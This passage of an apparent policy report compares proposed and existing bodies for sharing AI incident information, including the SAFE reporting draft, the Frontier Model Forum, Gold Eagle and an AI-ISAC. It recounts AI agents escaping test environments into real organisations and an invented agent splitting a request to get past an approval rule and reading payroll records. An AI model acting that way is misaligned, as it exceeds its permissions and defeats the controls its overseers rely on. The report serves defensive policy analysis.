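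Attackers can download open models too. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, Gene Moody of the security firm Action1 points out that people who run a model on their own hardware can remove its safety controls. Nvidia accepts that people can misuse open models but replies that closed weights don't stop determined attackers from seeking powerful AI. Nvidia's reply doesn't address how much easier open weights make an attack. Swire's test also applies here. It weighs the help to attackers against the help to defenders, and the Hugging Face episode is evidence only about defenders.

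Open weights would also not have stopped Marlow's agent from reading the payroll records, because the agent had permission to open them. The alliance largely agrees that the model is only part of the problem. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that the harness, the software that supplies an agent's context and carries out its actions, determines how the agent behaves in practice. The foundation wants developers to make harnesses open to inspection and testing too.

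Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument. Bluewin observes that a more varied and open market could increase demand for Nvidia's chips, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic profit from exclusive access to their closed models. Nvidia also has a political aim. The US government was reportedly considering restrictions on powerful Chinese models when the alliance began. Tech.eu reports that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, told an audience in Prague that the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" on regulation. John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that many AI security initiatives try to set industry standards before governments step in.

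SAFE's procedures would apply equally to open and closed systems, so a company could disagree with Nvidia's view of open models and still use the exchange. But a developer of closed models might hesitate to disclose its failures to a group that campaigns for open ones.

### The developers outside the alliance

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the four developers whose models broke into real organisations during the tests of 2026, have not joined the alliance. They were still missing from Nvidia's list of members in late October. Irregular, the testing firm that all four had used, isn't on the list either.

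At the Open Source Summit in Prague, someone asked Weatherford why OpenAI was not a member. He replied that several big companies had not signed and that the Linux Foundation was vetting a queue of "hundreds and hundreds" more. It is unclear from the answer Tech.eu quotes whether OpenAI had applied. Opposition to open models is at best a partial explanation for the companies' absence. According to Tech.eu, OpenAI and Google signed the open letter that led to the alliance, and both have released open-weight models, as has Meta.

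Some of these developers' failures could still reach SAFE. As a member, Hugging Face could have reported the July attack as its victim. Its report would have included the traces the agents left on its systems, but only OpenAI held the agents' instructions, permissions and the history of the test environment. Members that run agents on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could also report failures in their own set-ups, and another freight company might learn more from those than from a laboratory's test. SAFE would miss the problems that the developers find internally, such as OpenAI's observations in May that its agents were reaching the internet.

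Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the software company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that the major developers need to take part. He also wants the industry to agree who is liable when an agent exceeds its task. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it is unclear how much influence SAFE will have while OpenAI and Anthropic remain outside it.

### What members would have to report

Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE, which the Linux Foundation published for comment on 4 August. As Axios describes the draft, members would agree to report an event in which an AI system does any of the following:

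- enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation

Members would also report "certain near misses". The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A company that thought its agent was in a simulation could explain this, but would still have to report the event.

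Applied to cases from earlier sections, these rules would probably work as follows.

| Case | Reportable? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations during tests that were supposed to be offline | Yes; the mistaken belief doesn't matter |
| Google's model enters three companies, then withdraws | Yes; unauthorised access is enough |
| OpenAI sees agents reach the internet from a closed test in May | Depends on which near misses count |
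| Marlow's agent reads salary records | Probably, as a breach of confidential information |
| Marlow's booking system refuses a bulk change | Depends on which near misses count |
| Coding agents delete their own company's scratch tables | Probably not |

The draft would have made the clearest difference to Google, because harm would not be the test.

The definition of a near miss matters just as much, because a narrow one would exclude OpenAI's observation in May, which could have been the earliest warning to other developers. Brandon James Allen of the security company Mitiga argues in the company's *SAFE Explained* that SAFE should look beyond harm to third parties, because most AI activity takes place inside a company's own boundaries. He adds that an AI's failure to do something can also be an incident.

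A wider definition would bring in more records like Marlow's, but it could also make them hard to find among routine refusals. A company with thousands of agents may see its systems refuse requests all day. SAFE could ask such a company for a quarterly count of refusals, and for a full record only when an agent finds a new way round a control, as Marlow's agent did when it split its request.

### Evidence from the whole system

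After a reportable event, members would preserve the agent's prompts, traces and tool calls, along with the identities, permissions and credentials it used. TinyFish's *What the evidence list actually defines*, from a vendor's newsletter, counts nine categories of evidence in all, including human approvals. It warns that such a list also determines which events remain invisible. For example, a company that never logged approvals might be unable to show that an agent had acted without one. SAFE could reduce this problem by treating a missing log as a control failure that members must report.

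Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of Mitiga, suggests that companies find their gaps before an incident by imagining that one of their agents went rogue yesterday and asking how much of the evidence they could produce. Mitiga sells software for collecting such evidence, but the exercise is free. Marlow could do it in an afternoon and would discover that it had switched off its alert for refused requests.

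The Linux Foundation says SAFE's reviews would cover models, safeguards, tools, runtime environments, monitoring, human operations and suppliers. The incidents of 2026 show why such a wide review is useful. A review of OpenAI's models alone would find that they were persistent, but not that on-call staff had let the test continue after an alert in June, and a review of Anthropic's models alone would miss the open connection at Irregular. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* adds containment and recovery, the ability to isolate an agent, remove its access and undo its actions. On the night of the payroll incident, Marlow had nobody on duty to do any of this until morning.

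Analysts would then look for control failures that recur across reports and publish guidance on them. The Linux Foundation lists five possible kinds, and Marlow's booking near miss could contribute to each.

| Kind of guidance | What Marlow's case might contribute |
|---|---|
| Reusable test | The saved help page, the employee's question and the number of runs |
| Machine-readable policy | An agent may change only the shipment that an employee has selected |
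| Detection rule | Raise an alert when an agent makes many small changes to one batch |
| Reference configuration | Recommended permissions for a booking agent |
| Incident response guidance | How to stop the agent, save what it read and find the bookings it altered |

The detection rule would catch only one form of the failure, because the agent might spread its changes over several batches instead. Another company could use the test to check whether the rule or the policy works on its own system.

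Recurring failures are a reasonable guide to where members should look. To learn which controls work, SAFE would also need figures from members that had no incidents, and the Linux Foundation's summary doesn't mention such figures.

### The deadlines, applied to the Medicare case

The table applies SAFE's timetable to OpenAI's intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal, although OpenAI hasn't joined the alliance and has no duty to follow its draft. The dates are uncertain, but the intrusion reportedly took place in June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and it notified the Australian side on 10 September. No exact date in August is available, so the table gives deadlines counted from both 1 August and 31 August, assuming that the timetable starts when a company finds the incident.

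| Step | Time allowed | If found on 1 August | If found on 31 August | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the affected organisation | As soon as possible | No fixed date | No fixed date | 10 September |
| Tell exposed customers | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No date given |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 6 August | 4 September | SAFE was only a draft |
| Publish preliminary facts | 30 days | 31 August | 30 September | Public by 6 October |
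| Report on repairs | 90 days | 30 October | 29 November | OpenAI described new monitoring; no date given |

OpenAI therefore took between 10 and 40 days to tell the organisation affected. Even ten days is hard to reconcile with "as soon as possible", but the phrase sets no specific limit, so OpenAI would not clearly have broken it. The vaguest deadline is thus the one for warning the organisation that most needs it. A practical reason for this is that a company may not know at first whose system its agent has entered. When Anthropic sent its first notices, it reached only two of its three victims.

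The fixed deadline for the confidential report could partly make up for this. OpenAI's report would have been due before it notified the Australians, whichever day in August it found the intrusion. SAFE's staff could then have asked whether the victim knew yet, and the draft would also give SAFE a role in notifying affected organisations.

Cybersecurity Dive describes the 72-hour rule as a deadline for telling customers about a "credible" exposure of data. Australians with Medicare records are not OpenAI's customers, so if the intrusion exposed any records, it is unclear whether the rule would have required OpenAI to tell them or allowed it to leave that to the Australian authorities. A rule that referred to "people whose data may be exposed" would be clearer.

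None of the deadlines would have shortened the gap of at least 32 days between the intrusion in June and its discovery in August.

OpenAI and Anthropic would easily have met the 30-day deadline with their July disclosures. Google, which knew about its cases in July but confirmed them only on 18 September, would have had to publish an account by 30 August at the latest, unless it could claim an exception.

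The exceptions may be broad. The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes publication within 30 days "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". Lawyers who already tell investigators not to write a final report could easily cite a legal constraint. SAFE could limit this by requiring a member that delays publication to name the constraint and give a date for reviewing it.

### Who would control the findings

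The Linux Foundation says SAFE should have independent governance so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls its findings. When the draft appeared, Nvidia still ran the alliance. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, calls it "a little troubling" for a single company to direct such a group and welcomes the handover, which he thinks will make companies more willing to contribute code, research and operational experience.

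The handover deals with who runs the alliance, but not with who would read the confidential reports. Cisco engineers reviewing a failure at Palo Alto Networks would be studying a competitor, whoever hosted the meeting. SAFE could avoid this by hiring its own analysts, or by giving members only records from which the analysts had removed identifying details. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* lists an independent data holder and a governance structure among the things that SAFE lacks.

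Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers", which should reassure companies that a regulator won't direct the exchange. But the term doesn't specify what observers may see, and a company would probably be less candid if a regulator could read its report.

Gabriel Accascina, a licensed pilot and former official of the UN Development Programme, thinks the draft gives public institutions too small a role. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* he notes that pilots report to NASA, a public body with no commercial interest, whereas SAFE would depend on the participating organisations and includes no international public institution. His precedent is the management of internet names and addresses. A 1998 US government plan led to a private body, ICANN, whose international legitimacy, in his view, did not match its power until 2016. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define incidents,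 design tests and distribute lessons from the start, without a veto or access to confidential reports.

This request is sensible because categories are hard to change once members have filed hundreds of records under them. It could also slow SAFE down. The alliance produced its draft in eight days, which it could hardly have done with a committee of international organisations. Accascina accepts that industry builds faster and doesn't want it to wait.

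He also worries about who decides what to publish. He would keep the reports confidential but make the lessons public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company involved could correct errors and point out specific risks, but could not be the sole judge of whether publication was safe. The Linux Foundation's summary rules out control by a single vendor, but doesn't specify whether a company could correct or block findings about its own incident. Without such a rule, a member might threaten to leave whenever it disliked a finding.

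### Reporting without immunity or penalties

SAFE has no safe harbour. According to TinyFish, the draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", so a company that preserves its logs for SAFE may later have to hand them to someone who is suing it. SAFE would create only part of this risk, because US law already requires a company that expects a lawsuit to keep relevant records. The written report would add more risk than the preserved logs, because in it the company would explain within four business days what went wrong, possibly before its lawyers know whether anyone will sue.

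Axios reports that the alliance is relying on security professionals' habit of sharing threat intelligence, although SAFE would need companies to describe their own mistakes as well as their attackers. Red Hat emphasises that the framework would distribute findings without assigning blame, but that promise can't bind a customer or a court.

Parnes is more hopeful and expects "engineers, not lawyers" to shape SAFE. He distinguishes rules meant for learning from rules meant for disclosure, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day deadline, which he thinks encourages companies to share as little as possible. But SAFE's confidential report would also be due in four business days, with a public one to follow, and a cautious company would have a lawyer read both. Engineers might write more freely if SAFE needed the company's consent to use anything from the confidential report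 in the public one, though SAFE would then have less to publish.

The draft's supporters also describe SAFE as voluntary and non-punitive. A company could decline to join, and a member that missed a deadline would risk little more than its reputation. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores argues that aviation has a further advantage, because air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without waiting for the pilot's report. He asks what leverage SAFE would have over companies that volunteer their own evidence. Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record, which doesn't exist now.

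Victims can sometimes do the controllers' job, as Hugging Face did in July. But two of Anthropic's victims had noticed nothing, and nobody outside a company would see a near miss like Marlow's. The records that Jacob Krell, writing in Infosecurity Magazine, expects to be the most valuable are also those for which SAFE would depend most on its members' honesty.

SAFE could penalise members that don't contribute by excluding them. This would conflict with Accascina's wish for public lessons, because a company that can read the lessons for free loses less by withholding its own failures. SAFE could partly satisfy both aims by giving contributors early warnings and more detailed records, then publishing the general lesson some weeks later. Marlow would then learn about a new way round its approval rule weeks before a competitor that had reported nothing.

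In Prague, someone asked Weatherford whether the alliance was a symbolic gesture by companies that would not share information with their rivals. He acknowledged that members would ask whether sharing was best for them, and pointed to how many had joined. Membership is weak evidence of willingness to share because it carries no binding obligation. The number of members that report a failure of their own would be much better evidence, and SAFE could publish it without naming anyone.

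No such number exists yet. In August, *What Is SAFE?*, a guide from the vendor Secure.com, said that SAFE had no launch date and no way to file a report. The alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments in early September, and Mitiga's page still called it a proposed framework in late November. None of these sources mentions a report SAFE has received or a company that has adopted its rules.

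## Developer forums, government clearinghouses and a proposed AI sharing centre

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are outside the alliance that drafted SAFE, but they belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members agreed in 2025 to share security information privately. Three of them are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The US government runs Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group within the standards organisation OASIS Open, publishes security guidance. Several groups have also proposed an ISAC for AI, and the table uses the broadest proposal.

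| | Frontier Model Forum | Coalition for Secure AI | SAFA (planned) | Gold Eagle | AI-ISAC (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Technology companies and AI developers | Undecided; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Three US agencies, with voluntary participants | AI developers, large users of AI, government |
| **What they share** | Model weaknesses, threats, dangerous capabilities | Guidance | Standards for testing, audits and incident reports | Software flaws found by AI, and patches | Incidents, near misses, threats, lessons |
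| **Who sees it** | Members | Anyone | Undecided | Software makers, then operators and agencies | Members, with different levels of access |
| **Legal protection** | Confidentiality and antitrust safeguards | Not needed for public guidance | None announced | The 2015 Act where it applies; possibly contract terms | Still to be designed |
| **Control results or proofs of repair** | No category for either | Advice, not results | Audits might produce both | Patches, but no stated retest | Defensive lessons; no stated proof of repair |
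| **Known output** | Jailbreak collections, guidance, test data; no figures | Published guidance | None | No figures | None |

Marlow Freight, the invented company with the faulty agents, could read the coalition's guidance but could not join the forum. Gold Eagle would have no use for most of what Marlow learned.

### The channel that developers already had

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the forum began with briefings on material that members had already published. For example, when Anthropic described several jailbreaks, the forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

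All the members signed the sharing agreement in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- threats, such as the methods and network addresses of people trying to break into a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or acting without human control

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) allows recipients to use what they learn for only nine purposes, including improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and repairing their own systems. A member could therefore fix its own model using information about a rival's failure, but could not use that information to win over the rival's customers.

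The agreement would cover information about a failed safeguard if the failure exposed a weakness in a model, but it has no category for safeguards that worked or for tests of repairs. Members may well share such results anyway, since the permitted uses include improving defences.

Outsiders know little about what members have shared through the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public statements, from March 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. In the February statement, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the forum reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum has also used this material to write guidance and build test datasets for requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. In May the forum claimed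 "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gave no example or number that outsiders could check.

The forum's best-documented use is against distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April 2026 Bloomberg report published in the Hindustan Times, says the three companies use the forum to detect unauthorised copying. OpenAI confirmed this, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment.

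In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a public warning issued in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of spreading the requests they use to copy models across many providers and routes so that no single provider notices. One developer may see only a few odd accounts, but several developers pooling their evidence might recognise a campaign.

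This information is also unusually easy to share because the culprit is an outsider, the sender doesn't have to admit a mistake, and every developer stands to lose money. Even so, Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* reports that the companies limit what they exchange because they aren't sure what antitrust law allows.

Anthropic has since estimated, from early evidence, that its new controls against copying have cut the data taken by 90 to 99% (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The range is wide, since ten times as much data gets out at 90% as at 99%, but the forum has published no figure for how well any of its claimed improvements work.

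The agent incidents of 2026 were a harder test of the forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the agreement more than a year before OpenAI saw its agents reach the internet in May. The agreement would have covered that observation as evidence of what models can do on their own, so OpenAI could have warned the other three in confidence. Anthropic searched its logs only after OpenAI's public admission, so either it received no earlier warning or the warning wasn't alarming enough to prompt a search.

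The agreement allows members to share but doesn't require them to, so they would probably have shared no more through a second channel with the same rules. The forum also had no way to include Irregular, which isn't a member.

### Standards for reporting, without reports

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

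Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which retells that report, lists four tasks for SAFA. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set qualifications for auditors, define how developers should carry out their voluntary promises, and write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. The planners disagreed about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some thought CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lacked the resources to do enough.

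The reporting guidelines could make developers' reports easier to compare. If they required each report to name the controls that failed and include the test used on the fix, Anthropic could check its own systems against a Google report without guessing what Google left out. But guidelines on how to write a report don't determine who receives it, and it is unclear from the press coverage whether other developers would.

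Stan reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that SAFA would be modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices US stockbrokers. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. SAFA would lack both advantages, and a developer that disliked its rules could leave.

The companies had wanted a government role. In the Chinese news report *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李 reports that the White House had drafted an executive order for a joint public-private regulator. The plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three developers to agree within the industry first.

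SAFA's first assessments are not expected to cover models from Meta and many developers of open models. Some in the industry fear that SAFA's standards could shut out competitors, especially those that release open models. SAFE, by contrast, does not include the main developers of closed models. If each body writes its own definition of an incident, a company that deals with both may have to describe the same failure twice.

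In late September the planners were still discussing possible leaders, some of whom nobody had yet approached. By early December there was no confirmed launch.

The Coalition for Secure AI has published advice on responding to AI incidents, and an effort called MOSAIC aims to align standards. Such work can help companies describe failures in the same terms, but they still have to share those descriptions with each other.

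Some political commitments could produce evidence worth sharing. On 3 December, the White House met the six companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are supposed to stop models from entering other systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer. A committee of each company's board would review compliance, so each board could find out whether its own company's controls work without learning about the other five companies.

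In a declaration announced in Paris on 9 November, seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, supported better incident reporting and a public directory of non-sensitive test results, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

### How Gold Eagle handles a flaw

The Treasury, the Department of War and CISA run Gold Eagle, which the government announced in July 2026. It is based on an executive order, and companies take part voluntarily.

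Suppose three companies use AI to examine the booking software that Marlow runs, and each tool reports that an outsider can read customers' addresses. Going by the legal guide on Mondaq, Gold Eagle would handle the reports roughly like this:

1. Intake: it receives all three reports.
2. Validation: it checks that the flaw is real.
3. Removal of duplicates: it recognises that the reports describe one flaw and combines them.
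4. Disclosure: it tells the software's maker through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure.
5. Repair: it helps to decide how urgent the flaw is, and passes information about the patch to the operators and agencies that need it.

Without the middle steps, the maker might have to read forty reports to learn about one flaw if forty companies ran similar tools on the same software. Gold Eagle is also meant to coordinate the searches, so that participants don't all examine the same product and leave others unchecked.

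Validation confirms that a flaw exists, but not that the patch removes it. The clearinghouse could check the patch with little extra work by asking one of the three companies to rerun its tool on the patched version and try a few variants of the original attack. Without this check, it may distribute an incomplete patch.

Gold Eagle's scope depends on how someone found a flaw. A person who finds one without AI should still report it through VINCE directly, and a company under attack should use the existing channels for incidents. Most AI agent failures are outside Gold Eagle's scope.

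| Finding | Would it fit Gold Eagle? |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents discover unknown flaws in JFrog's software | Yes |
| An AI tool finds that split requests get past the approval rule in Marlow's booking software | Probably, if the maker accepts it as a flaw |
| Marlow's agent has permission to open the payroll system | No: there is nothing for a maker to patch |
| OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alert | No: the failure was in how people responded |
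| An agent is inside another company's systems now | No: this is an incident |

Gold Eagle could therefore have handled only some of the findings from the Hugging Face intrusion. It could have taken the JFrog flaws, which already had a reporting route to the maker. It would not have covered the shared credentials, the weak isolation or the missed alert, although other developers could have checked their own systems for the same problems.

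CISA's other work has a similar limit. It warns the public about attackers, as in the distillation advisory, and directs civilian federal agencies to first fix the flaws that pose a demonstrable risk. At a security conference in August, its acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" because AI was finding so many flaws. A clearinghouse under that much pressure seems unlikely to welcome reports of badly chosen permissions as well.

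### Reports that stop at the regulator

Several laws require AI developers to report serious failures to a government. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between these reports, which usually go only from a company to an authority, and sharing, in which members of an exchange both send and receive information.

| Law | Who receives the report | Does it reach other companies? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The EU's AI Office for the most powerful general-purpose models; national authorities for high-risk systems | Not automatically |
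| California's frontier AI law | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only as part of an anonymous annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | Not automatically |

California exempts the individual reports from public-records requests, so developers should be more candid with the state because competitors can't use such requests to obtain the reports. However, the annual summary combines incidents, and other developers would learn little from a count of incidents unless the summary also described which controls had failed.

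A regulator could do more with the reports it receives. If three developers reported intrusions from the same firm's test environment, an official reading all three would notice the connection before any of the developers could, and could then alert the firm's other customers without naming anyone. The AI laws would need to give officials the authority and staff to do this.

The forum argues that near misses belong in voluntary channels. A duty to report every odd event would make the serious ones harder to spot, and companies would tell each other less if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. It also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable accounts, because the company won't yet know the cause. SAFE's timetable partly addresses this by letting companies provide preliminary facts first and an account of the repairs later.

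These are reasonable arguments, but they come from an organisation whose members would have to file the reports. The arguments also depend on companies using the voluntary channel. The forum would let its members decide whether to share early warnings like OpenAI's observation in May.

### How experts ranked a sharing centre

*AI Security Priorities*, which Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026, makes the most detailed case for an AI-ISAC. Its headline result is that sharing ranks second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, but this is not a ranking of the centre itself.

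The researchers started with five interviews, which helped them to draw up 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added more ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take. Two researchers searched for existing work on each project, and the team calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ [average effort × (existing efforts + 1)]

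The last term assumes that a new project would share the available benefit equally with existing ones. If three projects already exist, a new one would get a quarter of the score it would have if there were none.

"Information and incident sharing" was not one of the projects that the experts scored. Gekker and colleagues created it afterwards by merging three.

| Project the experts scored | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
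|---|---|---|
| Government shares intelligence about threats with AI developers | 46.75 (second) | 0.14 |
| Better organisations for sharing, such as an AI-ISAC | 37.89 (seventh) | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 (outside the top ten) | 0.59 (seventh) |

Government intelligence ranked second in importance. The protocols ranked sixth in cost-effectiveness, up from seventh after the researchers excluded a project already on the importance list. An AI-ISAC ranked seventh in importance and scored about a seventh as high as the protocols on cost-effectiveness.

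The experts thought a centre slightly more important than protocols. It scored low because the formula divides by effort multiplied by existing efforts, and that product was eight or nine times as large for a centre as for protocols. The experts therefore did not rate a centre as a good return on effort, though they may still have thought it worth having.

The importance ranking is also sensitive to a single expert's score. To match the wording of the scoring guide, the researchers converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. An expert who chooses 5 instead of 4 therefore adds 90 points to the total. The AI-ISAC project averaged 37.89. With 14 people at the workshop, that average is possible only if nine of them scored the project, with three giving it a 5 and four giving it a 4. If one of those four had chosen 5, the average would have been 47.89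 and the project would have ranked first.

Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are sensitive to individual judgement because the groups were small. They also acknowledge that they recruited experts partly through their own networks and could count only public efforts. Private exchanges between developers would be especially easy to miss.

The authors also declare commercial interests. Three work for Irregular, two of them as co-founders with shares in the company, and Irregular staff helped to design the interviews and the workshop. The authors say Irregular could gain business from their recommendations on attack testing, audits, security standards and public-private partnerships. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring agents. RAND, the research organisation where several authors work, had independent reviewers check the method and the recommendations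 for bias.

An AI-ISAC isn't among the recommendations that could benefit Irregular. It might even inconvenience the company, because members could use it to compare problems in Irregular's test environments.

### What another body would add

Gekker and colleagues argue that general cybersecurity channels aren't designed to collect reports of AI failures, remove sensitive details and pass the lessons to competing developers. Few people understand both machine learning and security, so a shared team of analysts would make better use of them than a separate team at every company. The lessons also need to be shared quickly, because a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months. Gekker and colleagues credit the forum with some coordination but want wider participation, more depth on security and more regular exchange of operational information.

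The proposed centre would collect reports of incidents and near misses, and lessons about defence, from developers and from large companies that use AI. It would charge fees, control who sees which information, link members' access to what they contribute, and help them respond to incidents together. It would need strong protection, since a database of members' weaknesses would be an obvious target.

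Other proposals use the same name for a narrower kind of centre. Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up their AI-ISAC to share intelligence about threats such as attempts to plant hidden behaviour in models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also proposed a centre, partly to combat distillation, according to Business Today. Both would be useful against attackers, but neither description suggests that the centre would cover Marlow's payroll incident, which had no attacker.

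The main argument against a new body is that building on existing ones would be quicker. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, made this argument to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He said that many developers already have voluntary channels to the government, the forum has its agreement, and established ISACs serve other industries. He would rather help these channels handle AI information than wait for a new institution to earn trust. He also asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export law, and on when the government might have to publish what companies tell it.

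Meserole runs one of the channels he wants to strengthen, but the events of 2026 give his argument some support. The four developers had a trusted, confidential forum, and it doesn't appear to have prompted any of them to search for similar failures. A new centre wouldn't change that unless it required members to report certain events or gave engineers a way to report without their leaders' approval.

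Someone who had taken part in the forum's work was more sceptical still. 李 recounts that this person told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry. New bodies also make reporting more complicated. A company that has just had an incident already has a dozen possible places to send a report, and each new one adds a form, a set of rules and another group of people who know about its weakness.

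The existing bodies still leave a gap. The forum said in February that it would try sharing with other frontier developers, but this would still exclude the freight companies, hospitals and banks that use their models. Those companies might be better served by sharing their records through their own industry's ISAC. Analysts at a transport ISAC would know why an agent that rebooks 340 shipments is dangerous, and its members run similar systems, but the analysts might know much less about how to test the agent.

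A small team of AI specialists could serve all the existing ISACs. The team could begin with a common protocol for incident reports, which the experts' scores suggest is better value, and help each ISAC analyse the reports it receives. It could also count the reports that no existing body would accept. If existing bodies were still turning away testing firms and companies like Marlow after a year, the case for a separate centre would be stronger, and those organisations could be its first members.

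## Whether sharing has improved defence: the measured results

Suppose Marlow Freight sends forty other freight companies its record of how the booking agent got past the approval rule. An evaluator could look for four outcomes.

| Outcome | Invented result for Marlow's record |
|---|---|
| Reports filed | Forty companies receive the record |
| Information new to the recipient | Sixteen of them didn't know that an agent could split a request |
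| Action taken | Four of the sixteen narrow their agent's permissions |
| Harm avoided | About 0.2 incidents a year |

The last figure assumes that each of the four companies had a 5% chance a year of such an incident and that the new permission removes that risk (4 × 0.05 = 0.2). On average, the record would prevent one incident every five years. Nobody can observe a prevented incident, so an evaluator has to estimate the number by comparing companies that received the record with similar companies that didn't.

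Deliveries are much easier to count. The available studies mostly measure the first two outcomes, and an exchange can do well on both while preventing very little.

### Reports filed

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) launched Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016. Agencies, companies and ISACs use this free service to send each other indicators and defensive measures automatically. CISA, which is part of DHS, runs it. The yearly figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

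| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants and the volume shared fell at very different rates. Between 2020 and 2021 the number of participants halved, but the volume fell by less than a fifth. Over the next year participation fell by only a tenth, while the volume fell by 92%, mainly because one federal agency that had shared about nine million items stopped taking part. In a September 2024 audit, the inspector general criticised the decline and CISA's weak efforts to recruit participants, as reported in FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

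The recovery in 2024 also came from a single participant, a security company that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without it, the total for the year would have been about 1.5 million. The actual total of 10.3 million counts items in both collections twice. Since the company added more than four million items to each, the number of distinct items may be little more than half that total.

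The volume of shared information grew by a factor of 2.6 between 2019 and 2020, but the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress on its quality in those two years. The office described the information as "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*).

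CISA has also struggled to say what the service costs. It spent $31 million on information sharing in 2021 and $35 million in 2022, according to The Record, but had no detailed breakdown. The 2025 report puts the running cost of AIS at an average of $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. Whether that is cheap depends on how many intrusions the service stops; one serious intrusion per participant every few years would be enough. The inspector general recommended that CISA weigh the costs against the benefits, and CISA agreed to finish doing so by 30 June 2026.

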